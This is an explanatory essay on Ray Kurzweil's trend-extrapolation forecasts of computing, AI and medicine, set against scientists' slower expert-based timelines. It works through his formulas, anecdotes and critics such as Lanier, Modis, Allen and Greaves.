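# Kurzweil against the scientists who expect breakthroughs to take many decades: weighing expert opinion against trend extrapolation

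## What Kurzweil and the scientists disagree about

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and author, uses trend extrapolation to predict when technologies will arrive. He fits a curve to past measurements, such as the computing power a dollar buys, and extends it. Scientists in the relevant fields usually base their forecasts on expert judgement about the problems that remain, and many expect the big breakthroughs much later than he does. Kurzweil thinks these scientists systematically misjudge the speed of progress, while many of them think his curves measure the wrong things.

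In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes two such disagreements. The first came during a debate about molecular manufacturing, or building objects molecule by molecule. An unnamed Nobel laureate on the panel dismissed the safety worries, saying that self-replicating machines on that scale were a hundred years off. Kurzweil replied that a hundred years was a reasonable estimate if progress stayed at its current rate. But because the rate doubles every decade, he said, the work would take only twenty-five calendar years.

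The second story comes from The Future of Life, a conference Time magazine held in Monterey, California, in 2003 for the fiftieth anniversary of the discovery of DNA's structure. The organisers asked the speakers what the next fifty years would bring. James Watson, the structure's co-discoverer, said that in fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they want without gaining weight. Kurzweil gave it five to ten years. Researchers had already done it in mice by blocking a gene that controls how fat cells store fat, and companies were developing drugs for people.

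Both stories depend on Kurzweil's own account. TIME's report from Monterey describes Watson shouting down an ethicist over stem cells but includes no forecast about diet drugs. The nanotechnology story is older than the book. Kurzweil was already telling it in a July 2000 talk, published as *The Human Machine Merger* (2001), so the twenty-five years he predicted ended in 2025. In a talk that November, Kurzweil (2001), in *The 21st Century*, placed the debate at Harvard and gave his answer as "20 or 25 years". The ten years he predicted for the drug ended in 2013, and in 2008 he still put it within ten years, according to the economics site Econlib (2008).

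### Kurzweil's diagnosis and his dates

Kurzweil was an inventor before he was a forecaster. As a schoolboy in the 1960s he built a computer and programmed it to write piano music in the style of dead composers, according to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*. He later developed the flatbed scanner, a reading machine for the blind and a synthesizer that imitates orchestral instruments, and Fortune credits him with founding ten companies. He had concluded that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, so he began to chart technologies in order to design for the components that would be on sale when he finished. The charts led him to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to build the next.

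If the law of accelerating returns holds, anyone who expects the next fifty years to resemble the last fifty will predict breakthroughs too late. Kurzweil calls the assumption that progress will continue at its present rate the "intuitive linear view." In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats this as an understandable mistake, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight and recent experience dominates memory. Even people who have watched the pace quicken therefore project the pace of the last few years.

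Kurzweil also thinks specialists suffer from what he calls scientist's pessimism. They are so absorbed in the details of a current problem that they miss where their field is heading, and they plan with the tools they have, although better ones will arrive before the work is done. He thinks their training makes this worse by teaching them to speak cautiously and seldom speculate past the next round of research.

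Kurzweil argues that long-range forecasts underestimate progress, but he accepts that people overestimate it in the short term because they leave out necessary details. Investors in the Internet bubble of 1997 to 2000 also expected more growth than any reasonable exponential trend would have produced.

Kurzweil's own stories show a gap in this diagnosis. Neither scientist, as he quotes them, explained where the number came from. Kurzweil himself added the claim that the laureate had projected the present rate of progress forward. The laureate may have reasoned that way, or may have used "a hundred years" to mean roughly "not in any future I can see".

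Kurzweil predicts that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do", a claim that the critical chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) discusses. He usually judges this by the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. By 2045 he expects the Singularity, a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, with people merging with AI and multiplying their own intelligence. When the host of Science Friday asked him in 2024 whether he still stood by both dates, he said he did, though he thought an AI would probably pass the Turing test before 2029.

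At least some experts now give earlier dates for AI than Kurzweil does. In an interview for BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, he recalled that after he first gave the 2029 date, in 1999, Stanford gathered a thousand people to discuss it, and they estimated a hundred years. He said 2029 now looks conservative because other experts say two or three years. His complaint about scientists who predict late dates currently fits medicine better. He now expects longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least a year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year, by 2032. Gefen (2026) reported in July, in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*, that scientists are intrigued by this but "far from convinced".

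### The scientists' answer

The scientists' strongest argument against Kurzweil is that a curve can forecast only what it measures. Computing power per dollar may keep doubling for another thirty years, and so may the amount of DNA that a laboratory can read for a dollar, but a breakthrough also depends on solving problems that nobody knows how to solve. Such a problem has no rate of progress to extrapolate. Someone who has worked on it for twenty years can at least name the obstacles, while the curve contains no information about them.

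A scientist can give this answer without thinking linearly, and can accept all of Kurzweil's exponential charts while still rejecting his dates.

In *The Future of Life*, Kurzweil (2003) fairly records objections he met at the Monterey conference. Susan Greenfield, who directed Britain's Royal Institution, disputed his forecasts of greatly extended lifespans. She said the technology did not exist yet and that he was underestimating the complexity of the genetic processes involved. Kurzweil replied that the human genome holds only about 30 million bytes of useful information. His reply addresses the length of the genetic instructions, but Greenfield was worried about what they do in the body, which can take a very long time to understand even if the instructions are short.

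Jaron Lanier, the computer scientist who coined the term "virtual reality", granted that hardware was doubling every year or so, but argued that software was making no exponential progress and that simulating biology would need both. "Software is still software," he told the meeting, according to Frederic Golden's report for Time, which spike66 (2003) posted to a mailing list under the title *time magazine article*. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and also at the meeting, disagreed. He held that software was improving as fast as hardware, and expected a trillionfold combined gain by 2030.

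Outside the conference, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that technologies such as nanotechnology were feasible, and debated this with Kurzweil in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*. The economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book when it came out and found that its case for superhuman AI depended mainly on Moore's law, in its original sense of a regular doubling of the transistors on a chip. Quiggin (2026) republished the review this October in *The Singularity has been postponed* because he thinks the book previewed nearly all the current claims about AI and economic growth.

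### Some terms, with examples

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. Kurzweil illustrates the difference with a lake on which the lily pads double every few days. Suppose they double every three days and now cover 1/128 of the water, a little under 1 percent. Over the last three days they gained 1/256 of the lake. If the owner assumes they will keep gaining 1/256 every three days, he will expect them to take just over two years to cover the rest. In fact they need only seven more doublings, which take three weeks. Both calculations start from the same observation, which is why Kurzweil believes a competent person can be wrong by such a large factor.

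A metric is a quantity that can be measured every year, such as the cost of sequencing a genome, while a milestone is an event that happens once, such as the first cure developed from a patient's genome. At Monterey, Craig Venter, whose company had raced the public project to sequence the human genome, said the cost of sequencing was falling by a factor of two to three each year, and he expected it to reach $1,000 per genome within a decade. But he also warned that the next step, from genes to the proteins they encode, would bring a tenfold increase in complexity. Trend extrapolation works directly on metrics. To predict the date of a milestone, a forecaster must also assume how the metric relates to it, and Kurzweil and the scientists disagree mostly about that assumption.

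The forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. In 2003, Watson's horizon was fifty years and Kurzweil's was five to ten, so Kurzweil's forecast could be checked by 2013, but Watson's can't be fully checked until 2053. This makes a fair comparison difficult, because a forecaster who picks early dates can accumulate visible misses long before most forecasts with late dates can be checked. If such a drug reached the market in 2030, Watson's statement that people would have it in fifty years would be true if it meant "by 2053", but 23 years too late if it was his best guess at the date.

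A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often her forecasts come true. If she gives 80 percent to each of fifty events, about forty should happen. If only twenty do, she was overconfident. A single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, since a well-calibrated forecaster who says 80 percent should miss one time in five. Nobody stated a probability in Kurzweil's two stories, so we cannot tell from them whether he or the scientists were overconfident.

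### Three questions that the dispute runs together

"When will this happen?" sounds like one question. For a forecast that starts from a curve it is really three:

1. Will the metric keep improving, and at what rate?
2. What level of the metric does the milestone need?
3. What else does the milestone need?

Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in his July 2000 talk illustrates the disagreement. He measured progress by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. He expected that number to keep growing, even though he thought chipmakers would run out of room to shrink the transistor within 12 to 15 years. Engineers had moved from relays to vacuum tubes to transistors as each approach reached its limits, and he expected them to move again, to three-dimensional circuits.

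For the level needed, he estimated what a brain does. He took 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, every connection performing 200 calculations per second, and multiplied:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

His curve put that much computing in a $1,000 machine around 2020. The estimate of the brain's computing is rough, but on an exponential curve even a large error moves the date fairly little. Critics can easily argue that a brain does far more. If computing per dollar doubles every year, as Kurzweil then believed, a requirement a thousand times higher delays the date by only ten years, because ten doublings multiply computing by about a thousand. If doubling takes longer, the delay grows in proportion.

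Kurzweil recognised that human-level AI needs more than computing power, and the other requirements are harder to meet. Computing power on that scale "won't automatically give us human levels of intelligence", he told the audience, because the organisation, the software and the embedded knowledge are equally important. He likewise concedes in the 2005 book that computer capacity is not the sole determinant of intelligence. But he extrapolates trends for the other requirements too. He said that the resolution of brain scans and the productivity of programmers were both improving exponentially, so engineers would learn the brain's methods in good time and copy them. Lanier disagreed, saying that software showed no such trend. Kurzweil and his critics agree that hardware is insufficient by itself, but disagree about whether the other requirements improve at a steady, measurable rate or depend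 on discoveries whose timing can't be predicted.

The same questions help to interpret the laureate's estimate of a hundred years. Kurzweil had a metric for nanotechnology too: engineers were shrinking devices by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade, which he thought would bring them to the nanometre scale in two or three decades. Even if that trend held, somebody would still have to design a machine that could copy itself. Kurzweil's conversion of a hundred years into twenty-five works if the laureate had a known amount of work in mind, which faster progress would finish sooner. But the laureate may have meant that no one knew how to design such a machine, in which case there was no known amount of work on which to base the conversion.

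Watson's drug is a different case because Kurzweil's reply, as he reports it, contains no metric. He argued from a result in mice, the drugs then in development and his guess at when the regulator's trials would begin. In his 2003 account of the conference, he added that the gene appears to be the same in mice and humans. This is the kind of expert judgement a drug company's own scientists might offer, and its weakness is that a treatment that works in mice may fail in people or harm them. Kurzweil's estimate of five to ten years did not come from an exponential curve, although he presents the exchange as exponential thinking against linear thinking.

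## How Kurzweil turns a trend into a date

To forecast from a curve, Kurzweil first chooses a metric. For computers, in his 2001 essay, he preferred the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, adjusted for inflation, to the more obvious number of transistors on a chip, which Moore's law originally described. His metric also captures improvements other than smaller transistors, such as better circuit design, and it applies to machines older than the transistor. He plotted 49 famous machines, from electromechanical calculators to the personal computers of the late 1990s.

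He plotted them on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by a fixed amount. On this scale, anything that doubles at regular intervals forms a straight line, which a forecaster can extend with a ruler. Kurzweil's data curved upwards even on this scale. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. He concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially, and called this "double" exponential growth.

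The law of accelerating returns is his explanation, and the essay includes a small mathematical model of it. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that engineers add to their knowledge at a speed proportional to the computing power they have:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW.

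A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially. Kurzweil then adds that spending on computers, N, also rises exponentially. This makes the second equation dW/dt = bNV, so the growth rate also rises exponentially, as in his data.

The weakest assumption is that twice the computing power always produces knowledge twice as fast. If each doubling made engineers only 40 percent faster because the remaining problems were harder, computing power would grow roughly as the square of time, and its percentage growth would shrink every year. Paul Allen's "complexity brake" is a related worry about science as a whole. Kurzweil supports the assumption mainly by showing that the model fits the twentieth century.

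To extend the curve he used a formula fitted to the data:

log₁₀(calculations per second per $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

Kurzweil then estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which this curve reaches around 2023. One cent would buy the same capacity around 2037, and $1,000 would buy the capacity of ten billion brains around 2049. The same essay also repeats the earlier date of around 2020 from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Both dates depend on his assumption that computers would come to specialise in the calculations neural networks need. He thought these calculations were at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones, and estimated that the saving brought the dates forward by about six years.

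### How the curve has held up

By 2005 Kurzweil's projection was more cautious. AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructed it in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) and found that he expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. The 2001 formula reaches that level around 2026.

The reconstruction also shows how Kurzweil arrived at 2045. He expected the world to be spending $10¹² a year on computing by 2030. At 10¹⁷ calculations per second for each $1,000, that buys 10²⁶ calculations per second of capacity each year, which is his figure for all human brains combined. He set the Singularity at about a billion times that level, which his curve reaches in the mid-2040s. AI Impacts describes this threshold as "a guess for how much machine computation is needed" to disrupt society. If he had chosen a million times instead, the date would have been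 four or five years earlier.

In *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil updated the chart to 2023 and reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. That is thirteen and a half doublings, or one every sixteen months, and he wrote that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". He had made a similar claim in 2017, at the event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, where he said that he first projected the curve in 1981, as far as 2050, and that 36 years later computing was "exactly where it should be". A projection made in advance is much better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards, and a ten-thousandfold improvement in under two decades is a real success for trend extrapolation.

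The 2001 formula has done worse. It implies a gain of about 220,000 times between 2005 and 2023, roughly twenty times what Kurzweil reports. The trend continued, but it didn't accelerate as he expected. According to The New Republic, computing power per dollar has multiplied 20 quadrillion times in 80 years, and in the 2024 book Kurzweil gives a gain of 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016. Both work out to one doubling every eighteen months. The pace since 2005, one doubling every sixteen months, is barely faster. *transcending moores law* (2009), which carries a version of the chart updated to 2016, still describes "a double exponential curve". In a talk that Coconote transcribed, Kurzweil tells his audience that the line on his current chart is straight.

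The chart in that talk tops out at 65 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 6.5 × 10¹³ for $1,000. This is about 300 times short of the 2 × 10¹⁶ that he expected by 2023. Newer chips are better. In another talk, found under the heading *Ray Kurzweil*, he says the gain since 1939 is 75 quadrillion times and that the latest point is an Nvidia chip. But even if $1,000 now buys ten times as much computation as the 65 billion figure implies, it still falls short by a factor of thirty. Closing that gap would take another six or seven years at sixteen months per doubling.

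Whether Kurzweil missed the date depends on how much computation it takes to match the brain. He assumed that every connection in the brain performs 200 calculations per second. If the average is nearer one, because most neurons are quiet most of the time, the requirement drops to 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and $1,000 already buys roughly that much computing power.

The assumed doubling time matters even more. Under the formula, $1,000 bought about 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second in 2000, 23 doublings below Kurzweil's estimate for the brain. Computing reaches that estimate in 2023 if it doubles every year, in 2034 if it doubles every eighteen months, and in 2046 if it doubles every two years. A tenfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only three to five years.

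### Turning a hundred years into twenty-five

Kurzweil uses similar arithmetic to correct other people's forecasts. He treated the Nobel laureate's hundred years as a hundred years of work at today's rate and asked how long that work would take if the rate doubled every ten years.

If today's rate is 1, the rate after t years is 2^(t/10). The work done in T years is the area under that curve, (10/ln 2) × (2^(T/10) − 1). Setting this equal to X years of work and solving for T gives:

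T = 10 log₂(1 + X ln 2/10).

For X = 100, the formula gives about 30 years. Kurzweil got 25, which follows if he applied the rate at the end of each decade to the whole decade. The first decade then yields 20 years of work, the second yields 40, and the remaining 40 take half of the third. He seems to have used the same shortcut for his claim that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress. Adding up the end-of-decade rates gives 20,460, while the formula gives about 14,800. For the laureate's machines, the correction moves the date from 2025 to 2030.

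The choice of ten years makes a much bigger difference:

| Rate of progress doubles every | 50 years of work take | 100 years of work take |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 15 years | 19 years |
| 10 years | 22 years | 30 years |
| 20 years | 29 years | 43 years |
| 50 years | 38 years | 63 years |
| never | 50 years | 100 years |

Two people who both believe in exponential progress can still disagree by decades about when the laureate's machines will arrive. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, Watson's fifty years for a diet drug become 22, still far more than the five to ten Kurzweil gave. The rate would have to double about every two and a half years to reduce fifty years to ten.

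The formula also works only if the expert ignored future improvements in tools. A biologist who says "fifty years" may already expect faster sequencing machines and better microscopes. Shortening her figure would then count the same acceleration twice.

Kurzweil's own wording has led at least one critic to a more extreme reading. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that the twentieth century's achievements amounted to about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000, and that the world would make another twenty years of progress by 2014, then another twenty in only seven years. *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, by the historian Michael Bess, continues the series by halving the interval each time. After fifteen steps, or about 27 years, a whole twentieth century of change would take eight hours, which Bess calls absurd. The result is absurd, but it doesn't follow from a rate that doubles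 every decade. After 27 years, such a rate is 6.5 times today's, and twenty years of progress take about three years. For the intervals to keep halving, the doubling time would have to shrink towards zero, and Kurzweil says explicitly that growth rates stay finite.

### What is a unit of progress?

To claim that progress doubles every decade, you need a way to measure it. *Machines of Loving Grace* points out that in Kurzweil's Singularity, "the rate of progress itself" shoots towards infinity. Computing per dollar and the cost of reading a genome both have units, but there is no agreed unit for progress in nanotechnology, let alone in technology as a whole. In 2001 Kurzweil estimated that the twentieth century amounted to 25 years of progress at the current rate, and in 2005 he put it at about 20, but nobody could say which figure is right.

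Some problems have no steady trend to extrapolate. TechTalks' *Is it time to retire futurism?* (2022) gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. According to the article, mathematicians didn't track progress towards a proof because "progress is zero until a breakthrough is achieved". This is slightly overstated, since partial results can bring a proof closer. But they don't add up at a steady rate, and a forecaster can't tell how many more are needed.

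Kurzweil measures progress by how long a "paradigm shift", or change in the basic approach to a problem, takes. He estimates that such shifts took tens of thousands of years in the Stone Age, a century or two by the year 1000, and only a few years by 2000, and that the time now halves every decade. His recent example is the World Wide Web, which a quarter of the people in rich countries were using within ten years of its invention. This example measures how fast people adopt an invention, which can speed up without researchers getting any faster at solving the problems that must be solved before an invention exists.

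### Milestones picked afterwards

Kurzweil's broadest evidence for acceleration is a chart of milestones from the origin of life through agriculture and the printing press to the personal computer. He plots the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, on logarithmic axes, and the points lie close to a straight line. The intervals shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the Web.

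In *Postscript Re*, a reply first published in 2000, Lanier (2001) asks whether Kurzweil is "stacking the deck" by choosing events that fit his trend line. A pessimist, he writes, could plot Sputnik, the Apollo landings, the space shuttle and the then-recent failures of Mars probes, and conclude that space exploration was winding down. Lanier rightly didn't believe that forecast, as reusable rockets have since pushed the number of launches to record levels. But he thought Kurzweil's optimism rested on essentially the same method.

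Kurzweil answered this objection in 2005 by combining fifteen lists of key events, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists differ in their events and dates, so the points scatter more, but they still show the trend. He also cites the physicist Theodore Modis, who grouped the events into 28 clusters and found the same progression.

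This shows that Kurzweil didn't rig his own list. But all fifteen lists may share a bias, because their compilers all looked back from about the same moment. People writing around 2000 would naturally count the telephone, the computer and the Web as separate events, while treating thousands of years of improvements to stone tools as one. The chart's design also forces recent gaps to be short. It measures time backwards from the present, so the gap after an event can never be longer than the time between that event and today.

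Veneer Magazine goes further and argues that Benjamin Franklin, drawing the same graph in the 1700s, would have found the singularity happening in his own day. This assumes that Franklin would have filled his list with recent inventions as freely as modern authors do, which is plausible but hard to test. The magazine also points out that any exponential curve drawn on an ordinary scale looks flat for most of its length and then seems to shoot upwards near the right-hand edge, wherever that edge is. Kurzweil calls the bend the "knee of the curve". In 2005 he thought the world was beginning to reach it, and in 2024 he wrote that society had entered the "sharply steepening part" in the early 2020s. An exponential curve has no such part, since it grows by the same percentage everywhere, and the apparent knee moves whenever someone redraws the graph with a later end date.

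Modis accepts most of the milestones but rejects the exponential curve. He argued in 2002 that the pace of change was about to slow, and in 2005 the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* asked him and four other members of its editorial board to review Kurzweil's book. He fits the milestones with a logistic curve, or S-curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off. According to *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, he puts its peak around 1990. Twenty years after his forecast, he compared the two curves in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. The exponential implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and he saw none of them. The logistic curve puts the next one around 2033, perhaps as a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

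Modis makes both curves testable by putting dates on them, which is more than most critics of Kurzweil have done. But he also decides what counts as a milestone, which is the weakness Lanier found in Kurzweil's chart. Someone else might choose the smartphone, gene editing or the neural networks behind today's AI, all of which arrived or took off close to the dates that Modis says passed without a milestone.

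### S-curves and the next paradigm

Many single technologies do follow S-curves. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010) sums up Modis's argument that growth which looks exponential at first usually turns out to be logistic. The trouble for a forecaster is that the two are almost identical early on. If y is the metric and L its ceiling, the logistic curve is:

y = L/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where m is the moment at which it reaches half the ceiling and k sets its early growth rate. When the metric has reached 10 percent of its ceiling, it lies 10 percent below the exponential curve that matched it at the start, and at 50 percent it lies 50 percent below. Real measurements often scatter by more than 10 percent, so a forecaster may have no sign of the ceiling until a few doublings before growth stalls.

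Kurzweil agrees that exponential growth in any single technology levels off. He described Moore's law as an S-curve and expected it to end by 2019. He claims that a new paradigm takes over as the old one approaches its limit, so successive S-curves together form a continuing exponential. He also answers the comparison with rabbits in Australia, which multiply exponentially until they run out of food. He argues that each generation of technology supplies better tools for the next, and that physical limits on computing won't matter in this century.

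The history of processors supports him. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* lists microprocessor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip completes each second, among the exponential trends in the 2005 book. Clock speed rose from 5 megahertz in 1978 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every 2.7 years. If this had continued, chips would now run at about 1,000 gigahertz, but the fastest desktop processors reach about 6, because faster ones overheat. A forecast based on clock speed would have been wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. Computing per dollar kept growing because engineers ran many processors in parallel. In *The Singularity*, Kurzweil (2001) had predicted "massively parallel" computers within fifteen or twenty years. He also expected them to be three-dimensional, but processors are still mostly flat.

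Airliners are a harder case for him. The DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 330 kilometres per hour, and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about three times that. Extended to 2026, the trend gives about 27,000 kilometres per hour, close to the speed of a satellite in low orbit. Today's airliners fly no faster than the 707. The supersonic Concorde was a new paradigm, but it burned too much fuel and made too much noise to cover its costs, and airlines retired it in 2003. The speed record for a crewed jet dates from 1976. Cars and planes did become much safer over the same period, but a forecaster extending the speed curve would have missed that improvement.

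Modis (2011), in *there will be no singularity extended*, accepts that one S-curve can follow another but adds that growth slows in between. Kurzweil points out such pauses in his own charts for memory and communications. In computing they have been short enough to disappear into the long-term trend, but in passenger aviation the pause has lasted more than sixty years. A forecaster who relies on the next paradigm therefore has to estimate when it will arrive, which the old curve doesn't show.

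Kurzweil has also narrowed his claim. In 2001 he wrote that the law of accelerating returns "applies to all of technology". In 2017 he told the Council on Foreign Relations that it covers "every information technology" but not every technology, which excludes airliners. This version is easier to defend, but it gives less support to predictions about nanotechnology or medicine unless they count as information technologies. Kurzweil thinks they do or soon will, and he told the same audience that food, clothing and buildings would follow once people could print them. He needs a way to identify an information technology before its curve is known, because if steady exponential improvement is the criterion, no technology could be a counterexample to the law.

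### From hardware to a working mind

Even a perfect extrapolation of a metric may be little help in predicting a milestone. Lanier gives the example of a 1966 forecast in *Time* magazine that by 2000 automation would free Americans from having to work, and each would receive a comfortable income simply for being a citizen. He notes that the trends behind the forecast were sound, since technology kept improving and productivity rose exponentially. But people went on working. He suggests several reasons, including growing inequality and a work ethic built into law and habit.

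Lanier and Kurzweil both recognised that AI still lacked the necessary software. Kurzweil expected engineers to get it chiefly by copying the brain. In his other 2001 piece, he relied on the trend in brain scanning to call it "conservative" to expect a complete map of the brain, with working models of every region, within thirty years.

His best evidence that better hardware leads to better software comes from neural networks rather than brain scanning. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil recalls a 1964 visit to the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, whose single-layer network could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt thought that more layers would solve the problem. In 1969, a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that single-layer networks can't do certain simple tasks, and most of the funding disappeared. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without having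 tested his idea. Networks with many layers, from which today's AI descends, became practical only in the 2010s, after computing per dollar had improved more than a billionfold.

A specialist who judged neural networks in 1975 by what they could do then would have been far too pessimistic, because the main obstacle was the price of computing. Kurzweil has cases like this in mind when he complains about scientists' pessimism. But somebody extending his curve in 1975 would have needed to know that many-layered networks were the right idea and how much computing they required. In 2001, Kurzweil still considered copying the brain the "most compelling" route, although he also mentioned training large neural networks, which is the route that worked.

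His date for human-level AI includes an allowance for these unknowns. The 2001 formula puts the hardware in 2023, and he expects the AI in 2029. The six-year gap is his own judgement of how long the software will take, which can't be calculated from the curve for computing per dollar. His first book, written in the 1980s, gave a range, which he described in 2001 as 2020 to 2050 and in 2017 as the early 2020s to the late 2030s.

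## Why scientists forecast long delays

Specialists forecasting a breakthrough usually start by listing the unsolved problems. They use the pace of recent work to estimate how long each will take, then add time for obstacles they can't foresee. Biologists who doubt Kurzweil's dates for defeating ageing reason in roughly this way.

The date also depends on how she combines the estimates. Suppose the breakthrough needs five solutions, each of which takes ten years on average and is equally likely to turn up in any year. If work on each problem has to wait for the one before it, the total averages fifty years. If five teams can work at the same time, the average wait for the last of them is

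10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) ≈ 23 years.

Two experts can therefore agree about every obstacle and still give dates 27 years apart. A date based on a list of obstacles will be too early if the list omits one, and too late if somebody finds a method that solves several at once or makes them irrelevant. An expert can't tell from the list whether somebody will find such a method.

Some of Kurzweil's critics give no date. Miguel Nicolelis, a neuroscientist at Duke University, holds that "no engineering can reproduce" the brain, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013). In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepted that people might have nanobots and superintelligent AIs in a century, but thought this less likely than enthusiasts supposed.

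### The complexity brake

In October 2011, MIT Technology Review published the fullest case against Kurzweil's timetable, "The Singularity Isn't Near", by Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. Allen had co-founded Microsoft and founded a brain research institute in Seattle. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves considered three routes to the software for human-level AI: understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three would probably fail to produce it by 2045.

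What they call the complexity brake is their reason for expecting slow progress. It runs as follows:

1. Software that thinks requires "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition", in a passage that the blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces.
2. Scientists have barely begun to acquire this understanding, so they would have to speed up enormously to have it by 2045.
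3. The deeper they go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. Understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more", as The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them.
4. Each advance therefore makes the next one more expensive, which slows progress even while the tools improve.

Copying a brain doesn't avoid the problem, because a scan can show how neurons connect without showing how they behave. Allen and Greaves also thought discovery was too irregular to extrapolate. In an excerpt in *Existential risk from AI*, they wrote that major conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted".

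If each advance takes more work than the last, understanding can grow linearly even while research tools improve exponentially. Suppose the tools become twice as powerful every decade, and each new layer of understanding takes twice as much work as the one before. Scientists would then complete one layer per decade indefinitely, and a scientist who took the intuitive linear view would be right.

Research has also become harder in the chip industry, which produced Kurzweil's best curve. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, calculates that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The doublings continued because companies kept hiring, which shows that enough money can offset the growing difficulty for decades.

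Allen and Greaves didn't measure how much their "complexity brake" slows brain science. AI Impacts points out that "slow" progress and a "far" goal don't imply that scientists will miss a particular date unless somebody can say how slow and how far. A year before Allen and Greaves, the biologist PZ Myers made the same complaint in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010), objecting that Kurzweil had no way to measure how much scientists know about the brain, how much they need to know, or how quickly they are learning.

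### Kurzweil's reply

In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read Kurzweil's 2005 book, which he had written to answer these same objections, including the claim that software was "stuck in the mud".

Allen and Greaves had said that the law of accelerating returns isn't a physical law, and that laws of its kind "will work until they don't". Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves predictably, and he thinks the same is true of individual research projects and technology overall. The comparison suits computing per dollar, to which thousands of engineers contribute, but it works much less well when everything depends on one discovery, because there are no others to average it with.

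In his main reply, Kurzweil took Allen to be saying that every neural circuit in the brain is unique, and called this impossible because the genome is far too small to specify them all. A rough calculation supports him. Identifying one of the brain's 100 billion neurons takes about 37 bits, so listing where each of its 100 trillion connections leads would take about 460 trillion bytes. Kurzweil estimates that the genome holds tens of millions of bytes of design information, which is millions of times less. The genome must therefore contain rules that the growing brain applies repeatedly. Kurzweil describes the cortex as about a billion pattern recognisers with "massive redundancy" in their wiring. He admits that learning adds a great deal of information after birth, but says that AI systems can learn too.

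This refutes the idea that scientists would have to understand 100 trillion separate design decisions. But, like his similar reply to Greenfield at Monterey, it leaves open how long they will need to understand the rules. The recipe for a typical protein, for comparison, is a chain of only a few hundred amino acids, yet biologists tried for about fifty years to calculate reliably how such a chain folds. Allen and Greaves would expect that kind of delay. The AI system AlphaFold largely solved the problem in 2020 by learning from known structures, without anyone having found an explanation of how the chains fold. Winsberg, in *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, treats AlphaFold as a sign that science can now advance without simple theories.

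### How the arguments have aged

Allen and Greaves were right that brain science would move slowly. In 2024, researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain. The fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and a human brain has about 600,000 times as many. Scientists still have no account of human thought detailed enough for an engineer to write software from it.

Allen and Greaves were wrong that AI had to wait for a scientific understanding of human cognition. In 2012, a year after their article, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. Larger networks, trained on more data, led to today's language models. Engineers design the network and the training procedure, but the network develops its methods during training, and researchers can only partly explain them. Allen and Greaves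 had considered whether AI could be built from scratch, but they dismissed the idea because AI research didn't seem to be improving exponentially and because they expected the complexity brake to slow it too.

They thought AI was too brittle to infer, for instance, that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. Today's chatbots make such inferences easily. A commenter in the forum thread *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule* had suspected that by the time an AI could do this, strong AI would not be far off.

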